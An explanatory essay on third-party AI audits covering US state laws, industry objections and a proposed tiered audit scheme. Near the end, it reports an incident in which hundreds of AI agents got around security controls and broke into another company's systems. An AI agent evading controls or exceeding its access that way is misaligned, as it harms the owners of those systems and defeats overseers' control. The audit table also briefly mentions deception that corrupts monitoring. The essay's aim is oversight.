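# Third-party audits of AI: why vendors resist them and whether binding rules change that

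## What a third-party AI audit is and how a rule can require one

A third-party AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a body independent of both the company and its customers. The auditor reports whether the system or company meets a stated standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the company's own published safety policy. Accountants audit company finances in much the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. A buyer or regulator who wants to know whether an AI system is safe or lawful mostly has to rely on a self-declaration, a statement by the vendor that no outsider has checked.

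A vendor is any company that develops AI systems or sells them to others. Two imaginary vendors will serve as examples. The first sells a tool that scores job applications, and a hospital wants to use it to hire nurses. The second is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and it is about to release a new one. US state laws set the threshold for such models at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

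### Who does the checking

In a first-party audit, the vendor checks itself. The hiring-tool company's own staff compare the scores that men and women receive, and the frontier developer's safety team tests whether the new model would help someone build a weapon. Many large companies give this work to an internal audit department that reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines this option for frontier developers. Internal auditors can see almost everything, but they work for the company they are checking.

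A second-party audit is done by a vendor's customer or prospective customer. The hospital runs the tool on last year's applicants before it signs a contract, or pays a consultant to do so. A bank tests the new model inside its own network. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) gives public purchasing as the likely case for AI, with an agency checking a product for bias.

A third-party audit is done by a body that is not a party to the deal. Scholars disagree about whether an outsider still qualifies if the vendor pays for the audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organizations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an outsider hired by the company an "external" auditor, and counts regulators, journalists and nonprofits as third parties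 only if the company has not hired them.

Under that narrow definition, hardly any of the audits that US states have legislated for would count as third-party audits. The laws use the wider definition. California's SB 813, whose text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* page (2026), creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), private AI auditors that a state agency designates, and lets them charge the companies they assess. The definition doesn't settle whether the fee compromises the audit, which depends on how auditors behave.

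### Audits, evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as an umbrella term that includes evaluations and audits. They define an evaluation as a measurement or description of a property of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organization's records, technology and claims that gives other people assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets applicable standards.

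Suppose outside testers such as METR, a research organization that examines models for dangerous capabilities, find that a new frontier model can carry out a difficult cyberattack. Their test is an evaluation, which has no pass mark. An auditor would also check whether the developer did what it had promised to do if a model reached that level. Under *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), an external audit must end in an outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on.

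An impact assessment sets out whom a system might harm and how the organization will respond. The organization usually writes it itself. A certificate shows that an organization has met a particular standard, and it covers only what that standard covers. Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers already hold security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2. These support a claim about information security but don't cover whether the model will help with a bioweapon.

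| Check | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers measure how often the tool advances men and women | Testers measure how well the model performs cyberattacks |
| Impact assessment | The hospital writes down which applicants the tool could harm and what it will do about it | The developer writes down how the model could contribute to a disaster and which safeguards it plans |
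| Audit | An auditor compares the tool's record with a fixed standard for fairness and reports any failure | An auditor compares the developer's conduct with its published safety policy and reports any departure |
| Certificate | The vendor shows that its handling of applicants' data met a security standard | The developer shows the same for its computer systems |

Some third parties lend a developer expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, rather than test its claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the frontier developers' own industry body, lists this "supplementation" among the purposes of third-party assessment. A statement that third parties tested a model can therefore mean anything from an audit to extra help with the developer's own testing.

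Laws also use these labels loosely. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a yearly "bias audit". *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that an independent auditor must at least calculate selection or scoring rates and an "impact ratio" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the group the tool selects most often. If the tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no specific action on any result. By the definitions above, the required "bias audit" is an independent evaluation, not an audit.

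### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine a model, a product in use, or a company's safety practices. To examine the hiring tool's model, the auditor would run the scoring software on test applications. To examine the product in use, the auditor would look at what happened to real applicants. New York City normally requires data from employers' actual use of the tool and allows test data only when there is too little of that data. To examine the vendor's safety practices, the auditor would ask whether the vendor retests the tool after each update and who has the authority to withdraw it.

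Tests of a frontier model can show what it is able to do and whether it refuses dangerous requests, but not whether a thief could copy it from the developer's servers or whether managers would overrule a safety team that wanted to delay a release. A model can also cause harm when the developer uses it only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and they warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone checks one component and draws a conclusion about the organization.

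Gomez and colleagues, writing about internal audits, rate tests of the model as the most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities, but also as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, since people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance are cheaper and last longer, because the rules on who may stop a release seldom change, but they are less direct evidence of the harm a model could do.

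### How a rule can bind a vendor

Four kinds of commitment or rule can lead to an audit, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens to a vendor that refuses.

A vendor that breaks a **voluntary pledge** by turning an auditor away may lose some customers, but no official can fine it merely for refusing. SB 813 keeps audits voluntary, since no company has to hire an IVO to develop or deploy AI in California. The law does give companies a mild incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

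California's and New York's frontier AI laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), regards this as a self-described commitment, not an audit mandate. But California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a specific promise of outside testing seems to be enforceable. This gives cautious developers a reason to make vague promises, which leave the state little to enforce.

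An **audit duty** legally requires a company to be audited and penalizes it for refusing, but the company can keep selling its product while the government pursues the penalty. Illinois has enacted such a duty for large frontier developers. The first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

A **release gate** forbids the sale, release or use of a product until its vendor has passed a required check, so a vendor that refuses the check cannot lawfully bring its product to market. The EU's AI Act contains such a gate for products it classes as high-risk, including hiring tools. The vendor must first complete a conformity assessment, which the Act's *Annex VI* defines as the process of showing whether a system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, the assessment involves a notified body, an outside organization authorized by an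 EU state. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, vendors of hiring tools instead follow an internal control procedure, with no notified body involved. These rules are now due to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, and vendors will then pass the gate by declaring their own compliance.

A release gate for frontier models is still a proposal in the United States. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic. Amodei wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

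A **purchase condition** binds only vendors that want to sell to a particular buyer. If a state hospital system will contract only with audited vendors, the hiring-tool company can refuse the audit, lose that contract and sell to private hospitals instead. The condition puts more pressure on vendors when the buyer spends more and when more buyers adopt it.

New York City's hiring rule does not fit neatly into any one of these. An employer may not use a tool without an audit from the past year, but it may use one whose audit results are terrible. The duty falls on the employer, and Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, puts the penalties at $375 to $1,500 per violation. A vendor that refuses to help with an audit faces no penalty, though its customers in the city may no longer be able to use its tool lawfully.

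### The design choices behind later disputes

Two rules that both require a yearly third-party audit can produce very different results. The disputes are about who picks the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, what is made public and who can act on a bad result.

Audits differ in who chooses the auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares four types of auditor: public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the audited company, and internal auditors. An auditor selected by the company is flexible and easy to find, but has a reason to be lenient because it wants the company to choose it again. An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be chosen again, which gives it a reason to do good work, but the tendering is slow. Stein and colleagues call these idealized types and add that many publicly appointed auditors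 have their own conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting. New York City leaves the choice to employers and vendors and keeps no list of approved auditors.

**Who pays** for an audit is a separate question from who chooses the auditor, since a government could assign the auditor and still bill the vendor. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Illinois has a similar ban. Under either ban, an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

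**What the auditor may see.** *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) uses the term "black box audit" for an audit by an outsider who can only use the product as a customer would. Such an audit may reveal a good deal about the hiring tool, since anyone with enough applications and scores can compute the ratios. It reveals much less about a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, training records, governance documents and staff. Their four AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. They write that developers currently grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Vendors have reason to worry about granting it, because an auditor who can copy a model's inner workings can also leak them. Illinois lets developers forbid note-taking and require auditors to read documents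 on the premises.

Audit rules and proposals differ in what they make public. New York City employers must post a summary with the rates and ratios for each category. California's AB 1405 has the auditor give its report to the audited company, according to the legislative summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* page (2026). Anthropic's 2026 framework, which the California committee also quotes, would have the evaluator publish its own review and state where it disagrees with the developer. Almost everyone accepts that some details must stay secret, so what the public learns depends heavily on who decides what to redact.

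Audit rules differ in who can act on a bad result. In New York City, the department that enforces the audit rule can punish an employer for having no audit, but it refers complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the frontier law, so citizens cannot sue under that law even if an audit finds serious problems. A regulator with the power to stop a release, or a buyer willing to cancel a contract, could do more with the same report.

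### From disclosure laws to audit laws

In 2025, US states passed AI disclosure laws. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29 (California Governor's Office, 2025), and New York followed with the RAISE Act. In 2026, states turned to audits. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July, and California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (Transparency Coalition, 2026) adds Virginia's HB 797 to the list. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a shift from transparency to verification. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", with other states and possibly Congress to follow.

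## The software industry's case against mandatory audits

Much of the written case against compulsory AI audits comes from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Workday, which sells hiring software. In August 2025, BSA (2025) wrote to the California Senate to oppose AB 1405, the bill that set rules for AI auditors. A year later, BSA (2026) opposed SB 813, the bill on IVOs. Neither bill required any company to hire an auditor. A third California bill, AB 1018, would have required it of developers whose software helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed that bill in 2025.

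BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) opposes mandates "before there are consensus-based, international standards against which to conduct an audit", but accepts that some companies may find a voluntary audit worth the money. The California Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted AB 1018's audit requirement "fully deleted" and said that a five-year delay would not help. A legislature can meet BSA's objection by waiting or by designing the audit better, but neither would meet the Chamber's.

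### No agreed standard to audit against

The software trade association BSA argues that AI has too few standards for auditors to apply, so different auditors will measure the same product against different benchmarks. Mandatory audits would therefore make companies pay for results that nobody could rely on. For a tool used to hire nurses, one auditor might compare how often it advances men and women, while another might test whether high scorers turn out to be good nurses, and the tool could pass one audit and fail the other. BSA adds in its 2023 *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy* that companies could pick auditors for "the most favorable criteria, methods, and scope".

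Academic researchers also find the methods immature. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, write that few existing evaluation resources cover both how an organization builds a system and what the system does, and that few come with evidence that they work in practice. BSA also quotes the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, which judged internal evaluations "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations".

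NTIA nevertheless reached the opposite conclusion about policy, calling for independent audits of high-risk AI systems when it released the report that BSA quotes (NTIA, 2024). Kim and colleagues responded to the gap by building a third-party framework and testing a prototype.

How much the gap matters depends on what the auditor has to decide. There is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, so BSA's criticism would apply in full to an audit meant to decide that. But an auditor who checks whether a developer followed its published safety policy can use that policy as the standard. Auditors under AB 1018, a 2025 California bill, would also have had a standard. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill required developers to document their system's expected accuracy and any likely disparate impact (a different effect on a legally protected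 group). The auditor would then have checked the developer's compliance. The signed text of SB 813 on GovBuddy likewise defines an AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

BSA's argument is therefore strong against open-ended safety verdicts but weak against compliance audits. However, the public learns less from compliance audits, since a company can comply fully with a policy that requires little.

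### Too few auditors, and nobody to supervise them

BSA compares AI auditors with accountants. US law requires listed companies to have independent audits, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created, registers the auditors, inspects their work and disciplines those who break its rules. No such body oversees AI auditors, so BSA concludes that a mandate would send companies to people whose competence and honesty nobody has checked. SB 813 did not resolve BSA's concern, because applicants for IVO status would not have to show a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, or accreditation, yet the state's designation would carry weight with customers and courts.

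The Chamber also called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and suggested that perhaps only one company could do the work AB 1018 required. It argued that a mandate would let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees. In an earlier letter, from April, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained that auditors would face no standard of care and no liability, while the companies that hired them would have to answer for the auditors' mistakes.

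One reply is that a profession develops once the law creates demand for it, as accounting did. Congress began to require audited financial statements in the 1930s but created the oversight board only in 2002, after Enron collapsed. If Congress had waited for the safeguards that BSA now describes, it would have waited almost seventy years. But the same history also helps BSA, because the mandate produced plenty of auditors without making them reliable. Enron's auditors had approved its accounts. BSA also has the example of cybersecurity, where the profession grew mostly without a mandate. Customers ask vendors for SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and some states give legal protection to companies that comply with these standards.

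The shortage of auditors is an objection to broad mandates. AB 1018 covered software in many industries. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Illinois's audit law covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A few capable audit teams could handle those developers. OpenAI, a BSA member, publicly supported the Illinois law. Time would also help, since AB 1018's audits for developers were not due to begin until January 2030. The Chamber conceded in its April letter that the shortage "may change".

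The industry's position on supervision is harder to defend, because AB 1405 was an attempt to supervise auditors. The bill "sets minimum transparency, competency, and ethical standards" for them, according to its author's office, which is quoted in an analysis published by the California Legislature. The Chamber and three other trade groups opposed the bill while calling for "independent, standards-based and standards-bound professionals" who would face consequences for misconduct. The Assembly committee took their letter as a sign that the main obstacle was the missing framework rather than a lack of interest in audits.

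BSA's objections are circular. It raised concerns about AB 1018 because auditors had no professional framework, then opposed AB 1405, which would have started to build one. It also opposed SB 813, partly because California had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit, a decision AB 1018 would have made. A legislature that accepted all these objections would have nowhere to start. BSA's proposed solution is accreditation through existing national and international bodies. The American National Standards Institute, for example, already accredits companies that certify compliance with ISO's AI standards. Requiring IVOs to hold such accreditation would have been a sensible amendment to SB 813, but the need for it isn't a reason to reject the whole bill.

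### State rules and international standards

Vendors sell the same product in many states and countries. BSA argues that they need one set of standards, that bodies such as ISO already have a process for writing them, and that a state with its own criteria will diverge from the others. The trade group TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that vendors could face "best practices" that are technically incompatible. BSA also cites OMB Circular A-119, a US policy that favors international standards developed under private-sector leadership, though the circular instructs federal agencies and does not bind states.

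California met some of the industry's objections. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write AI standards. The Chamber objected that the members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on August 24, 2026 removed the commission and its standards. BSA welcomed the change but still opposed the bill, because the state would have to align its criteria with existing ones only "to the extent practicable". The signed law keeps that phrase. It also directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already undergone under similar requirements. If the agency accepts these audits readily, that will resolve much of the complaint about duplication.

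The objection applies to a patchwork of state schemes but not to a single federal audit law. BSA calls a single national law the most effective approach. A draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would license IVOs nationally.

Waiting for international agreement also has drawbacks. The Chamber notes that standards bodies work "over many years" to reach consensus, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Since the private sector leads standards work, the companies facing an audit would help decide when the standards were ready.

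### When a voluntary audit stops being voluntary

An audit counts as evidence under SB 813, so BSA reasons that a company with one can show it to the court, while a company without one may have to explain why. Cautious companies will therefore buy audits to defend themselves, making an audit "a de facto expectation", in BSA's words, although the legislature never voted to require it.

To prevent this, BSA asked for a sentence in the bill saying that negligence or liability could not be independently established by the absence of an audit, a decision not to hire an IVO, or a failure to follow one of the standards identified under the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill two weeks later without that sentence. The law does say that it creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", which covers the last item, but it doesn't give the same protection to a company that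 skipped the audit. BSA also complained that the bill did not explain who decides which standards count as "identified", and the signed text doesn't explain it either.

BSA is right about the drafting, but its prediction is less certain. A court could probably have heard about an audit even without the law. The pressure is also much weaker than in the first version of SB 813, which gave civil immunity for harms caused by AI that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The state has until January 2028 to set up the IVO system, so no one will know for some time how courts treat these audits. BSA's objection applies only to voluntary schemes, not to a law that openly required audits.

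### Trade secrets and model weights

BSA worries that outside audits would expose company secrets and consumers' personal data and give hackers new ways to break in. A frontier developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Chamber told California's senators that "no level of confidentiality requirements" would reassure developers enough to hand over their intellectual property to "potential competitors if not foreign adversaries".

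The Chamber's claim, if true, would rule out every third-party audit, however well designed. That is hard to reconcile with companies already letting accountants examine their finances and certifiers examine their security systems, both of which BSA describes as common. The Chamber also asked, in the coalition letter on AB 1405, for auditors to owe a duty of confidentiality, which makes little sense if no such duty could be enough.

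Careful design can reduce the risk a great deal:

- An auditor can test a frontier model on the developer's own computers, much as auditors in Illinois may have to read documents on the premises, and never hold a copy of the weights.
- Anthropic's 2026 proposal would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or size, but would leave them generally free to publish their concerns.
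- For the hiring tool, an auditor can calculate impact ratios from the number of applicants and selections in each group, so the hospital does not have to send anyone's name.

These measures address most of the worry about stolen weights and bulk personal data, but auditors will still remember what they read. Someone who studies a developer's training methods this year could work for a competitor next year. Only contracts, professional discipline and legal penalties can deal with that risk, so the strength of the trade-secret objection depends on how well auditors are supervised. AB 1405 partly addressed this. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, which summarizes the bill as it stood in March 2026, lists a ban on unauthorized disclosure.

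### Cost, delay and small firms

The 2025 version of AB 1018 would have required a developer to evaluate its own system and then pay an auditor to check that the evaluation complied with the bill. The Chamber complained that developers would have to "do the work twice over" and would pass the cost on to consumers. But it also wrote that "the auditor is not conducting the assessment", only checking compliance, and checking work usually costs less than doing it.

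The Chamber had a better point about enforcement. Three state bodies could already have taken developers to court over bad evaluations, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. To be useful, an audit would have to catch problems those bodies would miss. It could do so by examining companies that nobody had complained about, but it would add little if the auditor only checked that the paperwork was complete.

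A shortage of auditors could also cause delay. BSA expects audits to take longer while few people can do them, and the Chamber called yearly audits of every covered system "logistically impossible". Delay is a serious objection to requiring an audit before release, because vendors can't sell the product while they wait. But it is a minor objection if the law instead sets a realistic deadline for the audit, especially if it excuses vendors that tried and failed to find an auditor.

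The burden on small firms is the hardest of these objections to answer. BSA argues that small and medium-sized companies often can't afford to prepare for an audit and hire an auditor, whereas their existing staff could carry out an impact assessment. The Chamber wanted AB 1018 to exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer. It also objected that a business using someone else's software could sometimes take on the developer's duties, including the audit, once its decisions affected more than 6,000 people in three years. A staffing agency that screened 40 people a week would exceed that threshold.

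Exempting small companies from audits works well for frontier models, which small companies can rarely afford to train, but badly for hiring tools, because a vendor with 30 employees can score a million applicants. If every customer could rely on the same audit, a small vendor could spread the cost across its sales, but it would still pay more per sale than a large one. A legislature has to accept that burden, exempt small vendors and leave a gap in the rule, or subsidize the audits.

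### Impact assessments as the alternative

BSA supports laws that would require companies to run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments when AI makes important decisions about consumers. Under such laws, the hiring-tool vendor would keep looking for risks throughout the product's life, perhaps using the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its staff would examine the training data, design choices and test results, and record what could go wrong. The hospital would write its own assessment of how it used the tool.

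BSA sees several advantages in having companies assess their own systems. The people who know the system best do the work, many of them have written similar assessments under privacy laws, and no secrets leave the company. A regulator that suspects a problem can ask for the assessment during an investigation. BSA concludes that these assessments can hold companies accountable without the cost and risk of an outside audit.

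In its 2023 comments, BSA quotes a report that calls impact assessments practical "because they do not rely on technical standards". Workday, a BSA member that sells hiring software, produced the report with the consultancy Access Partnership. Without a standard, an assessment is easier to carry out but also almost impossible to fail.

The bigger weakness is that an impact assessment is itself a self-declaration. In 2023, BSA asked for assessments to stay confidential and for companies to "self-certify" that they had done them. The hospital would then learn that the vendor had written an assessment, but not whether it was thorough or what it found. BSA defends confidentiality by arguing that companies examine themselves less thoroughly when they expect outsiders to read the result. That is plausible and a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against an auditor who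 reads the assessment in confidence and publishes only a conclusion.

The power to demand assessments helps only if regulators know when to use it. A nurse whose application is rejected may never learn that software scored it, so she has no reason to complain. With a frontier model, the investigation might not start until after a disaster. Impact assessments can't replace audits, but they are still useful because they give auditors something to check.

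The Orange County Business Council (OCBC) opposed AB 1018 even after its audit requirement was removed, which suggests that dropping audits may not be enough to win business support. In September 2025, the bill's author postponed it for a year to allow talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents, LAist reported. By late August 2026, the text on GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) page required neither third-party audits nor impact assessments. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but objected to new compliance costs, the risk of lawsuits and a patchwork of state rules. The bill was awaiting a Senate vote on August 30, the last action GovBuddy recorded, and the two-year session has since ended, according to Alajaji's *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026). OCBC is only one local group,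 however, and the day after its statement, BSA repeated its support for compulsory impact assessments.

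## The case for independent auditors under public supervision

Supporters of independent auditing agree with the software industry that AI auditors are scarce and unsupervised. They propose that private firms and nonprofits examine vendors, while a body with public authority sets rules for those auditors, inspects their work and bars the bad ones. BSA wrote in its letter opposing SB 813 that a verification scheme's credibility depends on the quality of the organizations that do the assessments.

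*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, makes this case most fully. Some of its contributors have a stake in the conclusion, though not every contributor endorses every claim. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test or certify technology and might carry out the audits the paper recommends. Another works for Fathom, which a January 2026 analysis by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists as the source of SB 813.

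### Private auditors and a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". If a developer claims that hackers could not steal its model weights, the auditor checks whether that is true. Regardless of what the developer has claimed, the auditor also compares its systems and practices with the law, industry practice and the developer's own policies.

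These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out the social harms, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws would miss them. The proposal covers only companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Most vendors fall outside that group, including the company that sells the hiring tool, which would need some other kind of audit.

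Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving the auditing to governments because most struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to match the industry's pace. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. Yet their own evidence partly undercuts their case. Their main example of outsiders finding problems that developers then fixed before release comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments can evidently do some of this work well, but it is less clear whether they could do it for every frontier developer all year round.

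In a purely private system, auditors could compete by being lenient. The paper therefore calls for an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a nonprofit, able to pay more than a government agency, but the government would have the final say over its standards. It would accredit auditors and inspect their audits. If auditors broke the rules, it would fine them, withdraw their accreditation or refer them for enforcement. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion.

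The overseer could fall under the influence of AI companies, auditors or a single government. Brundage and colleagues suggest reserving a significant share of board seats for people from outside both industries, funding the overseer from several sources and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. The last suggestion would take years of negotiation, and they accept that the overseer may take a long time to set up. Until then, they rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

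### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be a few weeks of testing or a permanent presence inside the company. Readers can tell which kind an audit is from its AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through queries; limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
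| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; logs, safety documents and decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
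| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help with new kinds of cyberattack, and that it releases no model without its safety committee's approval. At AAL-1, the auditor tests the model with its safety filters on and off, reads the documents the developer supplies and interviews a few key staff. The auditor can then report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of the dangerous ability, but it mostly has to believe what the developer says about how the committee works.

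At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests. It also reads the committee's records, asks staff whether the committee really makes the decisions, and confirms customers are using the same model the auditor tested. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes nobody is actively deceiving it.

AAL-3 mostly removes that assumption. The auditors can look anywhere, and they track the developer's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the developer pays them. AAL-4 is for cases where a rich and determined company might be trying to cheat. Separate teams make unannounced inspections and test hardware for tampering, much as inspectors verify arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

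The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced could be defined as companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

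An AAL-1 audit, the recommended minimum, is better than a self-declaration because an outsider has tested the model, but a developer willing to lie would probably pass. People who support auditing because they distrust developers need AAL-3, which did not yet exist when the paper appeared.

Cost is a fairly weak objection, since a $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in Illinois's audit law. Giving auditors access is harder, because the higher levels of access require a developer to show outsiders nearly everything it has.

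Even a careful audit can become outdated, sometimes within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 and its earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, create parts of this system. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as voluntary and the first such AI safety law in the nation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world.

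The signed text of SB 813 on CalMatters gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor becomes an IVO. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must then consider whether each applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. It can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity.

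The law leaves most of the content to be decided later. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found.

Since no vendor has to hire an IVO, SB 813 supervises a service that nobody has to buy.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without joining a state registry. The signed text on CalMatters defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests a model for dangerous abilities but doesn't check legal compliance would apparently not need to register.

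Registered auditors have to follow several rules:

- They may not audit their own work, or a company in which they have an interest likely to bias them. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such an interest.
- They may not assign anyone who held a job with material responsibility for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company while it is under way.
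- The report must state what the auditor could not examine and whether the company followed its own safety rules, where these fall within the audit's scope.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct.

Licensed accountants can satisfy AB 1405's rules on independence and reporting by following their profession's existing standards. If an accountant violates AB 1405, the state's accountancy board investigates.

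The legislature weakened the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the signed law lets them take a job there the day after the audit ends. The legislature also removed the ban on disclosing confidential information, which had partly addressed vendors' fears about trade secrets, although the agency may adopt further professional standards.

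The biggest gap is the lack of routine inspection. California has a list of auditors and an agency that can investigate reports of misconduct, but the law doesn't require the agency to examine a sample of audits each year, and the agency doesn't routinely receive the audit reports. If an auditor is too easy on the hiring-tool vendor, the vendor has no reason to complain, the hospital may never see the report, and the rejected nurses don't know that an audit took place. An employee of the auditor might report the problem, so the whistleblower protection is more important than it looks.

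Virginia has gone more slowly. Its contribution, HB 797, is a study.

### Evaluators inside the company

The ASSURE Act (AB 1), a new California bill, would give the state a much larger role. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced it on December 7, 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release.

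Bauer-Kahan begins her case for the bill with incidents that summer in which developers lost control of AI agents. In one, hundreds of OpenAI agents got around security controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her office says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government, so the public has had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. An evaluator who already works inside the developer could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to announce it.

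Unlike SB 813, the bill would not let large developers decline or choose their evaluators, so evaluators would have less reason to please a company in the hope of being rehired. Their continuous presence would also make the arrangement more like AAL-3 than a few weeks of testing, if they received comparable access.

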